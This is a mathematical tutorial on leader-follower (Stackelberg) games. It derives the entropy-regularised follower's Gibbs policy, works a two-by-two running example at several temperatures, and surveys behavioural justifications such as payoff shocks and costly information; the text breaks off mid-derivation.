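# Entropy-regularised best responses in leader-follower games: deriving the follower's Gibbs policy and how the leader shapes it

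## Commitment, best responses and why an exact best response is hard to work with

A leader-follower game has two players. The leader commits to a policy, and the follower learns that policy before choosing its own. Economists also call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm fixes its output before a rival does. Security agencies have since used the model to plan patrols. A defender commits to a randomised patrol schedule, and an attacker observes the schedule before picking a target. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists systems deployed for Los Angeles airport, air marshals and the US Coast Guard, among others.

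The leader's best commitment depends on how the follower will respond. The simplest assumption is that the follower chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Under an entropy-regularised best response, the follower instead maximises its expected payoff plus a weighted reward for randomness, so it mostly picks good actions and changes its behaviour gradually as the leader's policy changes. It follows a Gibbs, or softmax, policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(value/temperature). A game with four outcomes shows what goes wrong without the reward for randomness.

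### Policies, payoffs and commitment

A policy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. It is pure if it puts probability 1 on a single action, and mixed otherwise. The leader's policy is $\mu$ and the follower's is $\nu$. When the leader plays action $a$ and the follower plays action $b$, the leader receives $u(a,b)$ and the follower receives $r(a,b)$.

The follower knows $\mu$ but not which action the leader will draw from it, so it averages its own payoff over $\mu$. This gives one number for each of its actions, the induced payoff:

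$$r^{\mu}(b) = \sum_a \mu(a)\, r(a,b).$$

A best response to $\mu$ is any follower policy that maximises $\sum_b \nu(b)\, r^{\mu}(b)$. This sum is a weighted average of the induced payoffs, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If one action is strictly best, the only best response is to play it with probability 1. If two actions tie for best, each is a best response, and so is every mixture of the two. Ties cause most of the difficulties described below.

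Commitment is a demanding assumption. It requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the leader's commitment before moving (Conitzer, 2016, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*). If the leader commits to a mixed policy, the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.

### The running game

The leader chooses between T and B, and the follower between L and R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

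| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

This is Conitzer's example with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs, which alters nobody's incentives.

Suppose first that the players choose simultaneously. T gives the leader a higher payoff than B whatever the follower does (2 against 1, or 4 against 3), so the leader plays T. The follower can work this out and plays L, which gives the leader 2. The pair (T, L) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies where neither player can gain by deviating alone.

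If the leader commits to B, the follower gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so it plays R and the leader gets 3. The leader gains by binding itself to an action that it would never otherwise take. Just announcing B would not work, because once the follower had settled on R, the leader could get 1 more by switching to T. The follower would foresee the switch and play L.

A mixed commitment does even better. If the leader plays T with probability $p$, the follower's expected payoffs are $p$ for L and $1-p$ for R, so R is its best response as long as $p$ is below 1/2. Against R, the leader expects $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, so it gains by raising $p$ towards 1/2 while keeping it below that value. Committing to $p = 0.49$ yields 3.49, and $p = 0.499$ yields 3.499. A leader that tosses a coin first and then commits to the resulting action doesn't get this gain, because the follower sees T or B before responding.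 The leader then gets 2 or 3 respectively, which averages 2.5 with a fair coin.

At exactly $p = 1/2$ the follower is indifferent. If it breaks the tie towards R, the leader gets 3.5, the best it can achieve in this game. This is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits optimally against a perfectly rational follower that breaks ties in the leader's favour. Under this convention, the leader always does at least as well by committing as in its favourite Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its policy from that equilibrium and the follower will respond at least as favourably as it did there. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a version that does not depend on the convention, showing that the leader's payoffs under commitment, taken as a set, are at least as high as its Nash payoffs.

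### The cliff at one half

Against L the leader expects $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. Its payoff as a function of its own policy is therefore

$$\begin{cases} 3 + p & \text{if } p < 1/2, \\ \text{between } 1.5 \text{ and } 3.5 & \text{if } p = 1/2, \\ 1 + p & \text{if } p > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

The follower switches from R to L at $p = 1/2$, where the leader's payoff peaks and then drops by 2. A leader that aims for $p = 0.49$ but plays 0.51 gets only 1.51. A small error about the follower's payoffs has a similar effect. If the follower's payoff at TL were 1.1 instead of 1, the follower would switch to L at about $p = 0.476$, and committing to $p = 0.49$ would earn the leader only 1.49.

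The optimum also depends on how we assume the follower breaks ties. If it breaks them against the leader, as in the weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's payoff at $p = 1/2$ is 1.5. No optimal commitment then exists, because for any $p$ below 1/2, a slightly larger $p$ gives the leader a higher payoff. According to *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018), researchers on security games adopted the strong version primarily because a weak equilibrium may not exist. That reason is mathematical convenience, and it doesn't show that attackers break ties in the defender's favour.

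The optimistic assumption has a reasonable defence, because the leader can avoid the tie. If it shifts its policy slightly, to 0.49, R becomes the unique best response and the leader loses very little. Bulinski and colleagues restate a theorem of von Stengel and Zamir that covers generic games, meaning all games except those with coincidences among the payoffs. In these games, the leader can get arbitrarily close to the optimistic value even when every tie is broken against it.

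But the reply protects only the value, not the recommended policy. Bulinski and colleagues call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that for almost all payoffs the optimal commitment is unique, and that it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. The likely reason is geometric. The leader's payoff is linear in $\mu$ over the region of policies that induce a given follower action, so it peaks at a corner of that region. Such a corner is either a pure policy or a point where the follower is indifferent between actions, and if payoffs are drawn at random, the leader will almost never be indifferent there too. The optimal commitment in the running game is unstable, and the leader's payoff differs by 2 units depending on how the follower breaks the tie.

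Shading can also fail outright. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, gives an example in which the follower has the same payoffs as in the running game, while the leader is risk-averse and faces two equally likely states. The leader gains from the follower's first action in one state and from its second in the other, so the leader wants the follower to mix evenly. An even mixture is a best response at $p = 1/2$. At every other $p$ the follower's unique best response is pure, so no nearby commitment produces anything close to the mixture the leader wants.

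Fixing a tie-breaking rule in advance does not help much either. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Stackelberg stopping games*, study games in which each player decides when to stop a process, and they assume that the follower always stops at its earliest optimal time. They still find a two-period example in which the leader has no optimal commitment, because the follower's response jumps.

In small games, the leader's best policy can still be computed. Conitzer describes an efficient method that takes the follower's actions one at a time, finds the leader's best policy among those to which that action is a best response, and keeps the best result. Here, R is a best response for $p$ up to 1/2 and gives the leader at most 3.5, while L is a best response for $p$ of at least 1/2 and gives at most 2, at $p = 1$. The method scales poorly once the follower plans over time, because it must then check whole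 plans instead of single actions. Two actions in each of ten states make 1,024 plans. Adjusting $p$ step by step in the direction that raises the leader's payoff fails badly, because the slope is 1 on both sides of the drop at $p = 1/2$ and gives no sign of it. A leader that starts at $p = 0.3$ with a payoff of 3.3 increases $p$ past 1/2 and continues to $p = 1$, where it gets 2.

One repair, developed in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), has the leader guard against every follower response whose payoff to the follower is within a margin $\delta$ of the best. With $\delta = 0.1$, L comes within the margin at $p = 0.45$, so the leader stays just below that and accepts a payoff of about 3.45. This is sensible protection against a follower that errs slightly, but the leader's guaranteed payoff still drops by 2, now at $p = 0.45$, so gradient-based optimisation is no easier.

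### Adding entropy

Entropy measures how random a policy is:

$$H(\nu) = -\sum_b \nu(b) \log \nu(b),$$

with natural logarithms and $0 \log 0$ counted as 0. With two actions, a certain choice has entropy 0, a 90:10 split has 0.325, and an even split has 0.693, the maximum. The regularised follower chooses $\nu$ to maximise

$$\sum_b \nu(b)\, r^{\mu}(b) + \tau H(\nu).$$

The weight $\tau > 0$, called the temperature, sets how much expected payoff the follower will give up for a given amount of randomness. We can compare four policies at two temperatures in the running game with $p = 0.4$, where the follower's expected payoff is 0.4 from L and 0.6 from R.

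| Probability of R | Expected payoff | Entropy | Objective at $\tau = 0.2$ | Objective at $\tau = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.580 | 0.325 | 0.645 | 0.587 |
| 0.7 | 0.540 | 0.611 | 0.662 | 0.552 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.639 | 0.514 |

The 70:30 policy is best at the higher temperature. At the lower temperature, the entropy term is too small to matter much, so playing R for certain is better than the other three policies.

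The follower now has exactly one best response to each leader policy, because expected payoff is linear in $\nu$ and entropy is strictly concave, so their sum has a single maximiser. Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, rely on this uniqueness to refer to a single follower response when they study how a leader can learn it from data. At $p = 1/2$, where L and R give the follower the same payoff, the entropy term alone determines the response, so the follower plays each with probability 1/2 and no tie-breaking convention is needed.

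The regularised follower's response also varies smoothly. As $p$ goes from 0.49 to 0.51, an exact best responder drops its probability of R from 1 to 0, while the regularised follower at $\tau = 0.2$ moves from 0.525 to 0.475. The leader's payoff becomes a continuous function of its policy, and its slopes now reflect the follower's reaction. A continuous function on a closed set of policies has a maximum, and Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) use this argument in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* to show that an optimal commitment exists against such a follower in a one-shot game. In the stopping games, Zhang and Zhou likewise add entropy to recover the existence of a type of equilibrium in which the leader has no wish to revise its plan later. When the entropy weight is small enough, these equilibria are approximate equilibria of the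 original game.

The steepness of the slope depends on $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.01$, the same small change in $p$ takes the probability of R from 0.88 to 0.12, which is almost a jump.

Smoothing can reduce the two players' payoffs by very different amounts. Sinha shows that the regularised response lowers the follower's original payoff by at most $\tau \log n$, where $n$ is the number of its actions. For two actions and $\tau = 0.2$, that is at most 0.139. The bound applies only to the follower. At $p = 1/2$ in the running game, the follower loses nothing by mixing evenly, since L and R give it the same payoff, but the leader gets 2.5 instead of the 3.5 it would get in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. This holds at every positive temperature, so a leader facing a smoothed follower does better to choose a different $p$.

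### Symbols for the temperature

The exponential, or "logit", form of noisy response entered game theory largely through *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995), where all players respond noisily to one another. Later authors have parametrised this form in incompatible ways.

| Source | Symbol | Conversion | A large value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha | $\tau$ | $\tau$ | a more random follower |
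| Zhang and Zhou | $\lambda$ | $\tau = \lambda$ | a more random follower |
| Milec and colleagues | $\lambda$ | $\tau = 1/\lambda$ | a more rational follower |
| Chen and colleagues | $\eta$ | $\tau = 1/\eta$ | a more rational follower |

The letter $\beta$ is also ambiguous. It usually denotes $1/\tau$, but some authors use it for the weight on the entropy term. The choice of convention changes the follower's policy. For the follower facing $p = 0.4$, $\lambda = 5$ means playing R with probability 0.73 under the convention of Milec and colleagues, but 0.51 if $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy.

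## Deriving the follower's response in a one-shot game

Once the leader has committed, the follower has an ordinary maximisation problem to solve. The leader's policy enters this problem only through the induced payoffs, so hold $\mu$ fixed for now and write $q(b)$ for $r^{\mu}(b)$. The follower has $n$ actions and chooses $\nu$ to maximise

$$J(\nu) = \sum_b \nu(b)\, q(b) + \tau H(\nu).$$

The solution is the Gibbs policy

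$$\nu^*(b) = \frac{\exp(q(b)/\tau)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{b'} \exp(q(b')/\tau).$$

The number $Z$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is called the partition function, a term from statistical physics. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, state the result in this form for a leader-follower game, writing $\eta$ for $1/\tau$. One standard way to derive the formula is with a Lagrange multiplier, which doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. The other uses an identity involving KL divergence, which can only verify a formula we already have, but also shows how far every other policy falls short of the optimum.

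### Using a Lagrange multiplier

The follower's probabilities must sum to one, and none can be negative. The second constraint never binds, because the best policy gives every action a positive probability. If a policy gave some action probability zero, the follower could move a small probability $\varepsilon$ to it from an action already in use. Expected payoff would change in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while entropy would rise by about $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$. Since $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, a small enough shift always gains more in entropy than it loses in payoff. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, noting that the gradient of entropy diverges at the boundary of the set of policies.

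In the running game with $p = 0.25$, the follower's expected payoff is 0.25 from L and 0.75 from R. If a follower that was certain to play R moves 1% of the probability to L, its expected payoff falls by 0.005 and, at $\tau = 0.5$, its weighted entropy rises by 0.028. At $\tau = 0.05$, the same shift would lower the sum of expected payoff and weighted entropy, but a much smaller one would raise it, and the best probability of L is about 0.00005.

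That leaves the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to it and form the Lagrangian

$$\sum_b \nu(b)\,\big[q(b) - \tau \log \nu(b)\big] + \lambda\Big(1 - \sum_b \nu(b)\Big).$$

The derivative of $\nu \log \nu$ is $\log \nu + 1$, so setting the derivative with respect to $\nu(b)$ to zero gives

$$q(b) - \tau \log \nu(b) - \tau - \lambda = 0.$$

Write $v$ for $\tau + \lambda$, which is the same for every action. Then $\nu(b) = \exp((q(b) - v)/\tau)$. These probabilities sum to one only if $v = \tau \log Z$, and substituting that value gives the Gibbs policy. Because $J$ is strictly concave, this stationary point is its only maximiser. The argument appears in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which also draws out a useful consequence. At the optimum,

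$$q(b) - \tau \log \nu^*(b) = v \quad \text{for every action } b.$$

Under the follower's optimal policy, an action's payoff plus $-\tau$ times the log of its probability is the same for every action. In the running game with $p = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the total is 0.25 + 0.657 = 0.907 for L and 0.75 + 0.157 = 0.907 for R. Conversely, any policy that equalises these totals is optimal, so comparing them is a quick way to check a numerically computed response.

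Averaging the equation over $\nu^*$ shows that $v$ equals $J(\nu^*)$, the most the follower can obtain. This is the soft value, also known as the log-sum-exp. *Bridging the Gap* calls the soft value "softmax", while other authors, including Akbaş and colleagues, use that word for the policy. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) traces the use of the word for the soft value to texts on optimisation, where the log-sum-exp serves as a smooth approximation to the maximum.

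The closed form depends on expected payoff being linear in $\nu$, which makes its derivative with respect to $\nu(b)$ the constant $q(b)$. In Sinha's games with risk-averse players, that derivative depends on the follower's own policy, so $\nu$ appears on both sides of the stationarity condition. Sinha therefore has to solve a system of equations numerically, with one equation for each action's log-odds relative to a reference action.

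### Using KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \nu') = \sum_b \nu(b) \log \frac{\nu(b)}{\nu'(b)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality $\log x \le x - 1$, which is an equality only at $x = 1$. Substituting $x = \nu'(b)/\nu(b)$, multiplying by $\nu(b)$ and summing over the actions that $\nu$ uses gives $-\mathrm{KL} \le \sum_b (\nu'(b) - \nu(b)) \le 0$. Swapping the two policies generally changes the divergence.

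Now compare an arbitrary policy $\nu$ with the Gibbs policy, for which $\log \nu^*(b) = q(b)/\tau - \log Z$. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \nu^*) = -H(\nu) - \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_b \nu(b)\, q(b) + \log Z.$$

The first two terms on the right are $-J(\nu)/\tau$, so

$$J(\nu) = \tau \log Z - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \nu^*).$$

The term $\tau \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\nu$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\nu = \nu^*$, so the Gibbs policy is the unique optimum. This argument doesn't need derivatives or concavity. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this result and several related ones from a more general version of the identity, using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative.

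The identity also gives the loss in the follower's regularised objective from each deviation, which is $\tau$ times the deviation's divergence from the Gibbs policy. In the running game with $p = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the losses are as follows.

| Probability of R | Expected payoff | Weighted entropy | Objective | Price of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.847 | 0.060 |
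| 0.731 | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.907 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.163 | 0.863 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.157 |

The middle row is the Gibbs policy, and its objective matches the soft value computed directly: $0.5 \log(e^{0.5} + e^{1.5}) = 0.907$.

Small deviations from the Gibbs probabilities barely reduce the follower's objective, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. A follower that plays R with probability 0.781 instead of 0.731 loses only about 0.003, but the leader's expected payoff changes by 0.1. So even a follower that really has this objective has little incentive to match the Gibbs probabilities exactly, and the difference may matter much more to the leader than to the follower.

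### What the formula guarantees

Several bounds follow in a line or two each. The soft value comes first, since the others lean on it. $Z$ is a sum of $n$ positive terms, the largest of which is $\exp(\max q/\tau)$. It is therefore at least that term and at most $n$ times it. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\tau$ gives

$$\max_b q(b) \;\le\; \tau \log Z \;\le\; \max_b q(b) + \tau \log n.$$

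In the running example, the soft value is 0.907, which lies between 0.75 and 1.097. It exceeds every payoff available to the follower because it includes the reward for entropy, so it is not the amount of money the follower earns.

The earlier bound of $\tau \log n$ on the payoff the follower sacrifices now has a short proof. The soft value is the expected payoff plus $\tau H(\nu^*)$, and it is at least $\max q$. The expected payoff therefore falls short of $\max q$ by at most $\tau H(\nu^*)$, which is at most $\tau \log n$ because no policy over $n$ actions has entropy above $\log n$. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) gives essentially this proof.

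The bound is loose. The entropy reaches $\log n$ only if the follower plays uniformly, and it does that only if all its payoffs are equal, in which case it loses nothing. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) proves a sharper limit of $\tau W((n-1)/e)$, where the Lambert function $W$ is defined by $W(x)e^{W(x)} = x$. The worst case is one in which all the inferior actions are worse than the best by the same amount $D$. The loss is then

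$$\frac{(n-1)\,D}{e^{D/\tau} + n - 1},$$

and choosing $D$ to maximise it yields the limit. For two actions the limit is $0.278\tau$, well below $\tau \log 2 = 0.693\tau$, and the follower reaches it when $D$ is about $1.28\tau$. If the gap is much smaller than that, mistakes cost little, and if it is much larger, the follower rarely makes them. The running example is close to the worst case. The follower loses 0.134, and the limit at $\tau = 0.5$ is 0.139.

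Milec and colleagues prove a bound that equals the sharp limit for two actions but grows by $0.368\tau$ with each further action. For ten actions, their bound on the loss is $3.22\tau$, while the simple logarithmic bound is $2.30\tau$ and the sharp limit is $1.10\tau$.

The formula also limits how often the follower makes any particular mistake. Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels $Z$, so an action that is worse than the best by $D$ has $\exp(-D/\tau)$ times the best action's probability. That probability is at most 1, hence

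$$\nu^*(b) \le \exp(-D/\tau).$$

An action worse than the best by 0.5 has probability at most 0.37 at $\tau = 0.5$, but at most 0.007 at $\tau = 0.1$. Because $Z$ is at most $n\exp(\max q/\tau)$, an action worse than the best by $D$ also has probability at least $\exp(-D/\tau)/n$.

The follower's policy depends only on differences between its payoffs. Adding a constant $c$ to every $q(b)$ multiplies each exponential and $Z$ by $\exp(c/\tau)$, so the policy stays the same and the soft value rises by $c$. A bonus that depends only on the leader's action has the same effect. For example, if the follower receives a bonus of 10 whenever the leader plays T, both induced payoffs rise by $10p$ and the follower behaves exactly as before. Data on its actions therefore cannot reveal the bonus, which is a problem when the leader has to estimate the follower's payoffs.

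Multiplying the follower's payoffs by a constant changes its response. Doubling them all has the same effect as halving the temperature $\tau$, so a value of $\tau$ means little unless we also know the scale of the payoffs.

### The running game at different temperatures

For general $p$, the follower expects $p$ from L and $1-p$ from R. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the Gibbs formula by $\exp((1-p)/\tau)$ gives

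$$\nu^*(R) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(1-2p)/\tau)}.$$

| $p$ | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.2$ | $\tau = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.550 | 0.599 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| 0.49 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.599 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.378 | 0.269 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

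As $\tau$ grows without bound, every $q(b)/\tau$ approaches zero, so the exponentials all approach 1 and the policy becomes uniform. As $\tau$ falls to zero, the bound $\exp(-D/\tau)$ goes to zero, and so does the probability of every inferior action. If one action is strictly best, the follower plays it with certainty in the limit. If several tie for best, their probabilities are equal at every temperature, so the limit is an even mixture of them.

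Whether a temperature counts as low depends on the gap between the payoffs. At $\tau = 0.05$, the follower almost always picks the better action when $p = 0.25$ and the gap is 0.5. When $p = 0.49$, the gap is only 0.02, and the same follower picks the worse action 40% of the time.

### Starting from a reference policy

Rewarding entropy pulls the follower towards the uniform policy. A follower with a habit or a default would be pulled towards that instead. Let $\rho$ be the reference policy and replace the reward for entropy with a penalty for departing from $\rho$:

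$$\sum_b \nu(b)\, q(b) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \rho).$$

In *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, Ortega (2024) interprets the penalty as the effort of moving from prior inclinations to a considered choice. This is one of several behavioural justifications for such penalties.

There is no need to solve the problem again. Expanding the divergence gives $-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\rho) = \tau H(\nu) + \tau\sum_b \nu(b)\log\rho(b)$, so this is the original problem with each payoff $q(b)$ replaced by $q(b) + \tau\log\rho(b)$. The solution is therefore

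$$\nu^*(b) = \frac{\rho(b)\exp(q(b)/\tau)}{Z_\rho}, \qquad Z_\rho = \sum_{b'} \rho(b')\exp(q(b')/\tau).$$

If $\rho$ is uniform, it cancels and the follower plays the ordinary Gibbs policy. The optimal value is $\tau \log n$ lower than under the entropy-regularised objective, because $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\rho) = \log n - H(\nu)$. Papers that use different objectives can therefore give the same policy but different optimal values.

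Some of the earlier guarantees change when the reference policy $\rho$ is not uniform. An action with $\rho(b) = 0$ keeps probability zero however good it is, because the penalty for using it would be infinite. At high temperatures the follower reverts to $\rho$ instead of playing uniformly, as Ortega and Braun show in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*. At low temperatures it still chooses the best action if $\rho$ gives that action positive probability.

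The bound on lost payoff also gets weaker. Playing the best action $b^*$ for certain incurs a penalty of $\tau \log(1/\rho(b^*))$, and the optimal policy must do at least as well, so the follower's payoff falls short of the maximum by at most this amount. Suppose the follower in the running game habitually plays R with probability 0.2. At $p = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.5$, its odds of R against L are $(0.2/0.8) \times e = 0.68$, so it plays R with probability 0.405, down from 0.731. It loses 0.298 in expected payoff, more than twice the limit for a follower without the habit. A leader that knows the payoffs and the temperature but not the habit would wrongly expect the follower to play R more often than L.

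### What the follower sees before it responds

The derivation so far assumes that the follower knows the leader's probabilities but not the action that the leader has drawn. Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, state this assumption explicitly. Other work uses the same vocabulary for a follower that sees the action itself. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), Formenti, Agrawal and Garg have one language model write a response to a prompt. A second model reads that response and writes an alternative designed to make a set of preference models disagree about which is better. The second model is the follower, and with regularisation it has a separate Gibbs response to each of the leader's actions:

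$$\nu^*(b \mid a) = \frac{\rho(b \mid a)\exp(r(a,b)/\tau)}{Z(a)}.$$

The two follower types behave differently in the running game when $p = 0.25$, $\tau = 0.5$ and the reference policy is uniform. The follower that sees only the leader's policy plays R with probability 0.731. The follower that sees the leader's action plays R with probability 0.119 after T and 0.881 after B, which averages to $0.25 \times 0.119 + 0.75 \times 0.881 = 0.690$ over the leader's draw.

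The difference arises where the follower averages over the leader's actions. If it sees only the policy, it must use the same $\nu(b)$ whatever $a$ turns out to be, so $\nu(b)$ can move outside the sum over $a$:

$$\sum_a \mu(a) \sum_b \nu(b)\, r(a,b) + \tau H(\nu) = \sum_b \nu(b) \underbrace{\sum_a \mu(a)\, r(a,b)}_{q(b)} + \tau H(\nu).$$

The follower averages its payoffs first and exponentiates the result. If it sees the action, its objective is

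$$\sum_a \mu(a)\Big[\sum_b \nu(b \mid a)\, r(a,b) + \tau H(\nu(\cdot \mid a))\Big].$$

Here $\nu(b \mid a)$ varies with $a$, so it has to stay inside the sum over $a$. The objective splits into a separate problem for each leader action, and we exponentiate the payoffs before averaging over the leader's actions. Because the Gibbs formula is not linear in the payoffs, averaging first would generally give a different result.

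In the running game, the two average responses coincide at $p = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$, and differ everywhere else. The gap widens as the follower becomes more rational. At $p = 0.25$ and very low temperature, a follower that sees only the policy almost always plays R, while one that sees the action plays R when the leader has drawn B, which is 75% of the time.

Seeing the leader's action never lowers the follower's average soft value. Akbaş and colleagues note that the soft value is a convex function of the payoffs, so the average of the soft values for the separate actions is at least as large as the soft value of the averaged payoffs. Here the follower's soft value averages 1.063 when it sees the action and is 0.907 when it doesn't.

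The leader no longer has a reason to randomise. The follower's reaction to T doesn't depend on how likely T was, so the leader's expected payoff is a weighted average of its payoffs from the pure actions. The best pure action is therefore at least as good as any mixture. Conitzer makes the same point about rational followers. Formenti and colleagues' leader still mixes, but only because they regularise its policy as well.

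Chen and colleagues study a more powerful leader, which can commit to a rule for choosing its action based on the follower's. The follower still doesn't know which action the leader will draw, so it averages its payoffs over the leader's actions before exponentiating, but the weights now depend on its own action: $q(b) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid b)\, r(a,b)$. In the running game, for example, the leader could commit to playing B after L, which would reduce the follower's payoff from L to 0 without changing its payoff from R.

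Karabag and colleagues also consider a follower that doesn't know the leader's policy and infers it from how often the leader has played each action in previous rounds. The follower averages its payoffs using these frequencies in place of $\mu$. They show that the resulting loss to the leader, relative to facing a follower that knows $\mu$, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ rounds. In the running game, a follower that has watched one round assumes the leader will certainly repeat the same action. It therefore plays R with probability 0.119 or 0.881, depending on which action it saw. This again averages 0.690, although the follower's choice is now unrelated to the leader's current draw. As the follower watches more rounds, the average approaches 0.731.

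## Choosing a justification for the entropy term, and testing it on people

A follower that values entropy plays the Gibbs policy, but the derivation doesn't explain why anyone would value entropy. Economists have reached the same formula by assuming that the follower's payoffs have hidden shocks, that avoiding mistakes takes effort, or that gathering information does. Mathematicians sometimes add entropy only because it makes a problem easier to solve. Data from a single commitment may fit all of these explanations equally well, but they predict different responses when the leader changes its policy, which is when the leader most needs a prediction.

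### Random payoff shocks

Suppose the follower always picks its best action, but the leader sees only part of the follower's payoffs. The follower adds a shock $\tau\varepsilon(b)$ to each induced payoff $q(b)$ and chooses the action with the highest total. It knows its own shocks, but the leader knows only their distribution, so the choice looks random to the leader even though the follower never randomises. McKelvey and Palfrey built their 1995 model of noisy play on such shocks.

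The Gibbs policy results if the shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, in which a value falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. To see why, fix an action $b$ and let its shock be $x$. It beats another action $b'$ if the shock to $b'$ is below $x + (q(b)-q(b'))/\tau$. Multiply these probabilities over all the other actions, weight the product by the density of $x$, which is $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, and integrate:

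$$\Pr(b) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\big(-S_b\, e^{-x}\big)\,dx, \qquad S_b = \sum_{b'} \exp\big((q(b')-q(b))/\tau\big).$$

Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns this into $\int_0^\infty e^{-S_b t}\,dt = 1/S_b$, which equals $\exp(q(b)/\tau)/Z$.

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay credit McFadden and Yellott with proving the converse, that random shocks produce the logit formula only if they follow an extreme-value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel. Matějka and McKay add that they know of no clear economic or psychological reason for shocks to have this distribution.

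On this account, $\tau$ measures the leader's ignorance. Each shock has a standard deviation of about $1.28\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ that is 0.64, which is larger than the gap of 0.5 between L and R when $p = 0.25$.

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) notes that the shocks may be errors in the follower's calculations or real parts of its payoff that the model leaves out. The follower behaves the same way under both interpretations, but its welfare differs. If the shocks are real and have mean zero, its expected payoff is the soft value, which is 0.907 at $p = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.5$. If they are errors, its expected payoff at the same values is 0.616. A leader that must offer the follower enough to participate therefore needs to know which interpretation is right.

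The shock account also suits a population of followers with different tastes, but a single temperature may not describe their average behaviour. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) cites a result by Golman that if individuals follow the logit formula with different temperatures, their aggregate behaviour does not follow it. Suppose half of the followers in the running game have $\tau = 0.1$ and half have $\tau = 1$. At $p = 0.25$ they play R 80.8% of the time on average, which matches a single follower with $\tau = 0.35$. At $p = 0.4$ that follower would play R 64% of the time, but the population would play it 71.5% of the time.

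### The effort of avoiding mistakes

Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, model a decision maker that knows what it wants but must make an effort to carry it out without slips. They subtract the disutility of that effort from its payoff, and give axioms for a form of disutility that yields the logit model as a special case. In the notation used here, a disutility of $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the uniform policy yields the logit model. A decision maker that makes no effort chooses uniformly at random, and the disutility grows as its policy moves further from uniform.

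This follower actually randomises, and $\tau$ measures how hard it is for the follower to choose precisely. Hurrying or distracting the follower would plausibly raise $\tau$ but would not change hidden tastes.

With random shocks, a follower gains from having extra actions even if they are no better than the others, because more draws make a high shock more likely. Under the effort-cost justification, the cost lowers the follower's value by $\tau\log n$, which cancels that gain. Mattsson and Weibull identify this adjustment for the number of alternatives as a difference from the usual random-shock approach.

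### Costly information

Matějka and McKay study a decision maker that is unsure of its payoffs and can investigate them before choosing. It may ask any questions it likes, but pays $\tau$ for each unit by which it expects to reduce the entropy of its beliefs. This cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions. If the true payoffs turn out to be $v$, the decision maker chooses action $b$ with probability

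$$P(b \mid v) = \frac{w(b)\exp(v(b)/\tau)}{\sum_{b'} w(b')\exp(v(b')/\tau)}.$$

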